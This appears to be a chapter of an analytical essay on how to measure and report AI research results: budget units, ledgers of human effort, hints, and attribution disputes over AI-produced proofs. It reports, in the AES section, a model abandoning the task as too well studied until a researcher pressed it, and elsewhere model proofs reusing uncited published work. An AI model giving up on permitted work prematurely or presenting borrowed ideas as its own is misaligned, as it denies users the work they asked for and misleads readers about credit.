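Which system wins can depend on the unit of the budget. Suppose system A, a frontier model in an elaborate harness, solves a problem in 40% of attempts, and each attempt uses 400,000 tokens, costs $8 and takes 30 minutes. System B, a small model in a plain harness, succeeds in 15% of attempts, and each attempt uses 100,000 tokens, costs $1 and takes 20 minutes. Attempts are independent, and in every row except the last, a free automatic checker recognises every correct answer.

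| Budget for each system | Attempts by A | Attempts by B | A's chance of success | B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 1 | 40% | 15% |
| 400,000 tokens | 1 | 4 | 40% | 48% |
| $8 | 1 | 8 | 40% | 73% |
| One hour, one attempt at a time | 2 | 3 | 64% | 39% |
| $168, including $20 for an expert to check each answer | 6 | 8 | 95% | 73% |

Comparing systems at an equal number of attempts is right when the user can submit only one answer or can't tell good answers from bad. Equal token budgets suit a comparison of two harnesses running the same model, because they show which harness gets better results from the same amount of model input and output. They work less well across models, since a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model. A buyer will usually want to compare systems at equal cost, and someone with a deadline will want to compare them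 at equal time. A time budget also has to specify how many attempts may run at once, because system B could make all eight of its attempts in 20 minutes if they ran in parallel.

The cost of checking answers matters, as in the earlier bug-hunting example. In the last row, each attempt costs $21 for B and $28 for A, so most of B's price advantage disappears.

Score per dollar cannot replace an equal-budget test, because it can rise while the score itself falls. In one of Lehmann and Vahdati's series, GPT-5.6 Sol's revisions to its harness cut the cost per game from $31.39 to $7.18, and the score on unseen games fell from 43.95 to 21.99. Points per dollar more than doubled, but a user who wanted the games completed was much worse off. An equal-budget test would compare one run of the original harness with about four runs of the revised one, and would need a rule for choosing or combining the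 four results.

### The minimum record

Readers can redo most of these calculations if a developer records five things:

1. The problems tried, including those abandoned, and how the developer chose the list.
2. The number of attempts at each problem, including restarts and attempts by earlier versions of the system.
3. The stopping rule, such as a fixed number of attempts, a spending limit or the first accepted answer.
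4. The selector at each stage, and how many answers went in and came out.
5. The cost of the failures, in the same units as the cost of the successes.

For results about harnesses, the list of attempts should include every configuration that the developer tested before settling on the final one.

A complete record can be short, as in this invented example: "We tried every problem on a published list of 300, with up to four attempts at each, and stopped at the first proof that Lean accepted. We spent $2,000 on the ten problems we solved and $70,000 on the rest." A reader could use this to calculate a success rate of 3.3% and a cost of $7,200 per solution.

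## Recording human effort

A developer can list every attempt and every dollar spent but omit the work people did. Somebody chose the problem, decided which answers were worth reading and perhaps spent weeks checking them. Announcements tend to give the model's running time instead, which can be a small part of the work.

### A ledger of hours

People can contribute to an AI result in eight ways: choosing the problem, building the harness and its verifier, prompting, hinting, filtering the answers, checking those that remain, searching the literature for earlier solutions, and writing up the result. A prompt sets the task or tells the model to continue, while a hint supplies part of the answer, such as a method to try.

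To compare results, the team has to spread shared work over all the results that used it:

hours per result = building hours / results served + running hours + checking hours + hours on failures / successes

Running hours cover choosing the problem and writing the prompts and hints for the run that worked. Checking hours cover everything people did with that run's output, including the literature search and the write-up. The last term covers the same kinds of work on problems that produced no result.

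In this invented case, a team spends 400 hours building a harness that eventually produces 20 results. One project yields four of them, and the team spends another 100 hours on problems it fails to solve. For one of the four, a mathematician spends 3 hours writing prompts and following the run, then 25 hours checking the proof, looking for earlier versions and writing the paper.

400/20 + 3 + 25 + 100/4 = 73 hours

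An announcement would probably mention the 3 hours. The time attributed to building the harness is the least certain figure, because it depends on how many results the harness later produces. If it produces only these four, each result's share of the building time rises from 20 hours to 100, and the total rises to 153. A team announcing its first result can't know which figure will be right, so it should report the 400 hours of building time separately.

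The total also combines hours from people who can't do each other's work. Feng and colleagues point out that only a handful of mathematicians may be able to judge a given research result. Twenty-five hours from one of them could be harder to obtain than 400 hours of programming, so the ledger should have a separate line for each role.

Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems shows how much work can remain after the model has finished. The agent ran from December 2 to 9, 2025, and the first round of human grading lasted until about December 21, when specialists took over. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest step was working out whether a solution already existed and whether it answered the intended question. Even at an assumed one hour per answer, grading the 200 gradable answers would take about 15 hours for each of the 13 useful ones. Feng and colleagues also warn that claims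 about AI accelerating science are usually based on successes and leave out the time people spend on wrong answers, subtle errors and possible plagiarism.

### Two attacks on ciphers

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives unusually detailed accounts of two results from Claude Mythos Preview. One is an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for a US digital-signature standard. The other is a faster attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, when it is weakened to 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. Each cost roughly $100,000 in computing.

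The HAWK attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify, but that total is mostly the work of the model's agents rather than human hours. One researcher worked with the model over a week, giving advice such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. The researcher's time could be anything from a few hours to a full working week. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, which makes it less likely that the central idea came from a person.

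For AES, people wrote only a few short messages after building the harness. But Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the result and write the paper. The model found the method in a week, and two of the researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it. At an assumed $150 an hour, 300 hours of checking would add $45,000 to the computing bill.

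The difference in checking time comes mostly from the kind of result. Anthropic could run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovered a key. The AES attack needs about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, far too many for anyone to run, so people had to check the argument themselves. The human effort behind an AI result therefore depends heavily on whether an automatic check exists, and two results that needed equally little prompting can differ by hundreds of hours of checking.

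### When a sentence matters more than a month

Hours measure influence poorly, because one sentence can contain the decisive idea. In the AES work, for example, the first runs ended without a result, and Claude wrote that AES was too well studied to contain anything easy to find. A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote the harness to search for new ideas, and the next runs made progress on a 6-round version of AES.

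The researcher next asked why the model wasn't working on 7 rounds, which is where the published attack came from. In three more messages over the following days, the researcher rejected simple attacks, a change of cipher and any "low hanging fruit". The five messages contain no cryptography and may have taken a few minutes to write, but without them the project would quite possibly have ended with the first runs. Anthropic calls the discovery almost entirely autonomous, which is fair for the mathematics but not for the choice of target or the decision to continue. OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, has a similar history. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* attributes the success of GPT-5.6 Sol to an instruction not to give up.

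Hints with technical content can be worth even more. Suppose a proof requires one of 50 equally plausible methods, and an agent takes 10 hours to test each. Trying them in random order takes 255 hours on average. A colleague might name the right one in a minute, saving an average of 245 hours. Naming it conveys log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information, whether the colleague guessed or spent a career learning which method works.

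Researchers rarely have a list of equally likely methods, so it is usually more practical to test the hint by ablation, restarting the system several times from just before the hint was given, with and without it. The Pharos proof described earlier comes close to such a test. The agent finished sooner when it had expert hints at the start, but with only one run of each kind, the difference could be luck.

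Editing a few lines of code can have the same effect as giving a hint. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs that improve an existing solution to a mathematical problem. In one test, the goal was to find a function that makes a certain ratio, which cannot exceed 1, as large as possible. The evolved program reached 0.9512 by itself, short of AlphaEvolve's record of 0.96102. A human expert then edited the program and started it from AlphaEvolve's solution. After fifteen rounds of improvement, it reached 0.96258, a new record.

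The expert made small edits that let the program divide the function into 1.6 million steps instead of at most 32,768, removed a cutoff that would have erased very small values, and allowed more iterations. Most of the rise from 0.9512 (0.0098 out of 0.0114) came from using AlphaEvolve's solution as the starting point, and the edited program added the last 0.0016. But the unedited program's grid was too coarse to refine AlphaEvolve's 50,000-step function properly, so the record needed both the borrowed solution and the human edits.

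On a second problem, packing hexagons into a larger hexagon, an expert's edits produced records for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons that the unedited program had missed. Kravatskiy and colleagues then tried replacing the expert with Gemini 3 Pro, whose edits made the packing of 11 hexagons slightly worse, with a side length of 3.9270 instead of 3.9245. This is weak evidence that the work required a person, because the model could change only constants and settings, while the expert had replaced the optimisation method. The expert's edits did not improve the packing of 11 hexagons either. A better test would give both the same freedom on 14, 17 and 23 hexagons.

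A program's name may not show whether a person or a model edited it. Kravatskiy and colleagues use the name ImprovEvolve+E for the human-edited programs in these two problems, but also for a program that Gemini 3.1 Pro edited in a third. A reader who saw only the results table could easily assume that a person had helped with all three.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Ideas can also reach a system from people outside the team. This possibility is central to a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The proof resolves one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. A group of about 10,000 agents found it 88 hours after the first agents started.

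OpenAI's account includes a lot of human steering. Staff chose the problems after hearing a rumour on September 1 that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes question to separate groups of agents and gave other agents easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. When nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the solution. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them to other groups, including the one that found the proof.

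By this account, the follow-up prompts used only the agents' own results, so staff directed the search without supplying the mathematics. OpenAI reports using about 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes and 300 billion for all the problems, but does not report staff hours.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the Euler equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports both sides. Buckmaster says that on August 15 the pair found a solution with a smooth outside force. Their approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and he knew of almost nobody else using it, so he saw "a bright red flag" when he heard that OpenAI's proof also involved an outside force. He had put drafts of the work into Codex and says OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it had trained its model on them. He had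 not seen OpenAI's proof and says he is not making an accusation.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its public release. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It says the proofs differ significantly and points out that its agents solved the version of the Euler problem without an outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge solved the version with one. It acknowledges that the pair solved that version first and says it offered to show them all its prompts.

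The two sides also disagree about what happened when they spoke. Buckmaster says OpenAI first described the run as a model that had simply received the problem statement, and that it emerged later in the conversation that a whole team had been involved. He also says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted Alpöge removed from a paper's author list. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies trying to take away credit for Alpöge's own work and has apologised for a remark about a rival's career.

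A complete log of prompts could show whether anyone at OpenAI passed the pair's method to the agents, but not whether the pair's drafts had influenced the model through training. Investigators would have to search the training data for the drafts, and finding them there would still not prove that they had made a difference. Investigators could test this directly by training the model again without the drafts, but that would be extremely expensive.

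Nobody disputes that the rumour played a part. It may have contained no mathematics, but it suggested that problems of this kind had become solvable. According to Live Science, OpenAI representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, so even a hint about where to spend the money was valuable. The mathematician Terence Tao warns that if a rumour can set off such an effort, researchers may stop sharing promising directions.

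### Missing citations

A proof can also use someone's published idea without citing it. In August 2026, mathematicians raised this complaint about two of the ten results from OpenAI's Astra model. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the result on packing balls in high-dimensional spaces depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, and the group theory result combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

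Miller says the omissions look systematic and point to research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies group theory, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas correctly and blames the company's publicity. After the complaints, OpenAI revised its claim that the problems had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. A spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the results' correctness, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

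Missing citations make the model's contribution look larger, because readers who don't know the earlier papers will credit the model with the whole argument. The model still contributes something when it builds on earlier papers. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the group theory result both creative and elementary.

The same problem has come up with other proofs. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* had already complained that very similar ideas in the literature went uncredited. In First Proof's second batch, several solutions to problem 2 reused phrasing and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say referees would have flagged a human submission like this for plagiarism.

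Logs can only partly show whether a model borrowed a solution. Feng and colleagues searched the record of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure it had not copied its rediscovered solutions directly from published ones. They caution that the model could still have absorbed a solution during training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". A specialist's literature search is slower but can catch both kinds of borrowing, so it should have its own entry in the record of human effort.

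### Transcripts, cards and levels

OpenAI's entry in First Proof's first batch shows how hard it is to reconstruct human guidance afterwards. Staff suggested retries, chose among attempts, and showed some proofs to experts before asking the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also passed text between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. OpenAI says the feedback was meant to make the reasoning easier to check, but a request to clarify a particular step can also reveal where an error is.

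The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the researchers did not keep clear transcripts. OpenAI later published an appendix of prompts intended to simulate what staff had done by hand, but according to The Stack it had tested this method on only one of the proofs. If the method worked repeatedly on all five proofs that OpenAI considers probably correct, it would show that the model could produce them without improvised help, but not what people contributed in February. The Sociable quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

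Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* notes that Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight problems between them, compared with three for the public. Outsiders had to guess why, and the article lists better unreleased models, better harnesses and undisclosed help from mathematicians as possible explanations. Google said its entry involved no human intervention, but First Proof had no way to verify that in the first batch.

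The organisers solved this problem in the second batch by running every system themselves. For a separate community experiment that began in June 2026, they asked participants for a complete transcript that specified all human involvement, and a record of the resources used, such as the number or cost of tokens. The two records are more useful together. If a transcript accounts for 2 million tokens but the bill shows 50 million, the participant probably made other attempts or used a model whose reasoning the transcript omits. Neither record would reveal that a participant had worked out the key step on paper before writing the first prompt.

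Feng and colleagues made "Human-AI Interaction Cards" for their own papers. Each card is a one-page summary of what the people asked or did and what the model produced, in order, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The format works well for readers who want to know who supplied the main idea. We can check how much it captures by comparing the three published cards with what Feng and colleagues say elsewhere in the same paper.

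| Result | Human steps on the card | What the card omits |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights | Three questions, one for each type of group | The project grew out of a benchmark problem that no model could solve at first |
| Independent sets in networks | Two questions, then working out the proof from Aletheia's outline | The researchers gave the second question to other models too, and found only Aletheia's answer useful |
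| Generalised Erdős problem | One question, a first generalisation with a request for another, then the final theorem and proof | The exchange was too messy to repeat exactly |

The cards record prompts well, but much of the steering happened outside the prompts. Picking the one useful answer from several models is a human contribution that no prompt records. The cards also don't show that three of the research papers came from unexpected successes in a wider benchmarking effort in which most problems saw no progress. Adding a line for discarded runs and another for how the problem was chosen would fix most of this with little extra work.

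Feng and colleagues also propose a scale with two axes. One is autonomy:

- H means that the core mathematics is human and the AI's part is minor.
- C means that people and AI both contributed something essential.
- A means that the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

The other axis is mathematical significance, from 0 (negligible novelty) through 2 (publishable in a research journal) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). They rate the eigenweights paper A2 and the paper on independent sets C2. Separating the axes helps because an autonomous result can be trivial, and several of Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems rate only A0.

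The autonomy levels depend on judgements that a transcript can't always support. Level A still allows people to pose the question and correct minor errors, so five messages that keep a project going might not change the rating. If a conversation with a model leads a mathematician to the key idea but the model adds no mathematics, the result is rated H, even if the research would never have happened otherwise. Two papers are rated H partly because the human authors could have supplied the AI's parts themselves, which is a claim about what would have happened without the AI. The people making that claim also have an interest in the answer. Feng and colleagues note that companies have reasons to exaggerate what AI did and that mathematicians can gain publicity by doing the same.

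Brief disclosures can leave the amount of human effort unclear, as in two papers on minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect every point in a network with the lowest total weight. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas of their algorithm "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They said they had verified, simplified and clarified it, which sounds like level A. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) says that the researchers developed the ideas "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra", which could be level H or level C, depending on who suggested what. Neither statement gives the hours people worked, so the verification and simplification in the first case could have taken an afternoon or several weeks.

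### Estimates of time and of share

People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

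The slowdown may be out of date. METR began another experiment in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that tasks took about 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for new recruits (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. METR suspected that the true saving was larger, because many programmers avoided submitting tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The first trial is still good evidence that people can be badly wrong when they feel that AI has saved them time.

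To say "this would have taken us a month", people have to imagine the same project without AI, which the programmers in METR's study did badly. Recording the hours they spent is easier, especially if they log them each day. A useful ledger would keep those hours separate from the imagined savings and mark the savings as estimates.

Companies have started to use models for this kind of judgement. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

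The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a unit of work. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 projects, each of which would take a person one day, and people lead the other 74, which take five days each. Claude's share is 26% by number of projects but under 7% by days of work. It is also unclear who "led" a project like the one in the AES messages, where Claude did nearly all the work but a researcher chose the target and refused to let it change.

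The ratings can contain errors as well. If a rating model correctly identifies 90% of the work that Claude led and wrongly assigns Claude 10% of the work that people led, a reported 26% corresponds to a true share of 20%:

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%

The February result of under 1% suggests that the rater rarely credited Claude with leading work that people had led. If it had made that error on 10% of human-led work, it would have reported about 10% even if Claude had led nothing. Such errors could have become more common by August, because Claude was doing more of the writing and coding in projects that people still directed, and a rater might mistake a large volume of output for leadership.

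The increase is therefore better supported than the exact level. Anthropic could test both by randomly sampling projects from each month and asking the people involved who chose the goal, who proposed the approach and who decided when to stop. They should answer before seeing the model's rating. Their memories would be imperfect too, so outside reviewers should check some of the answers against the original transcripts.
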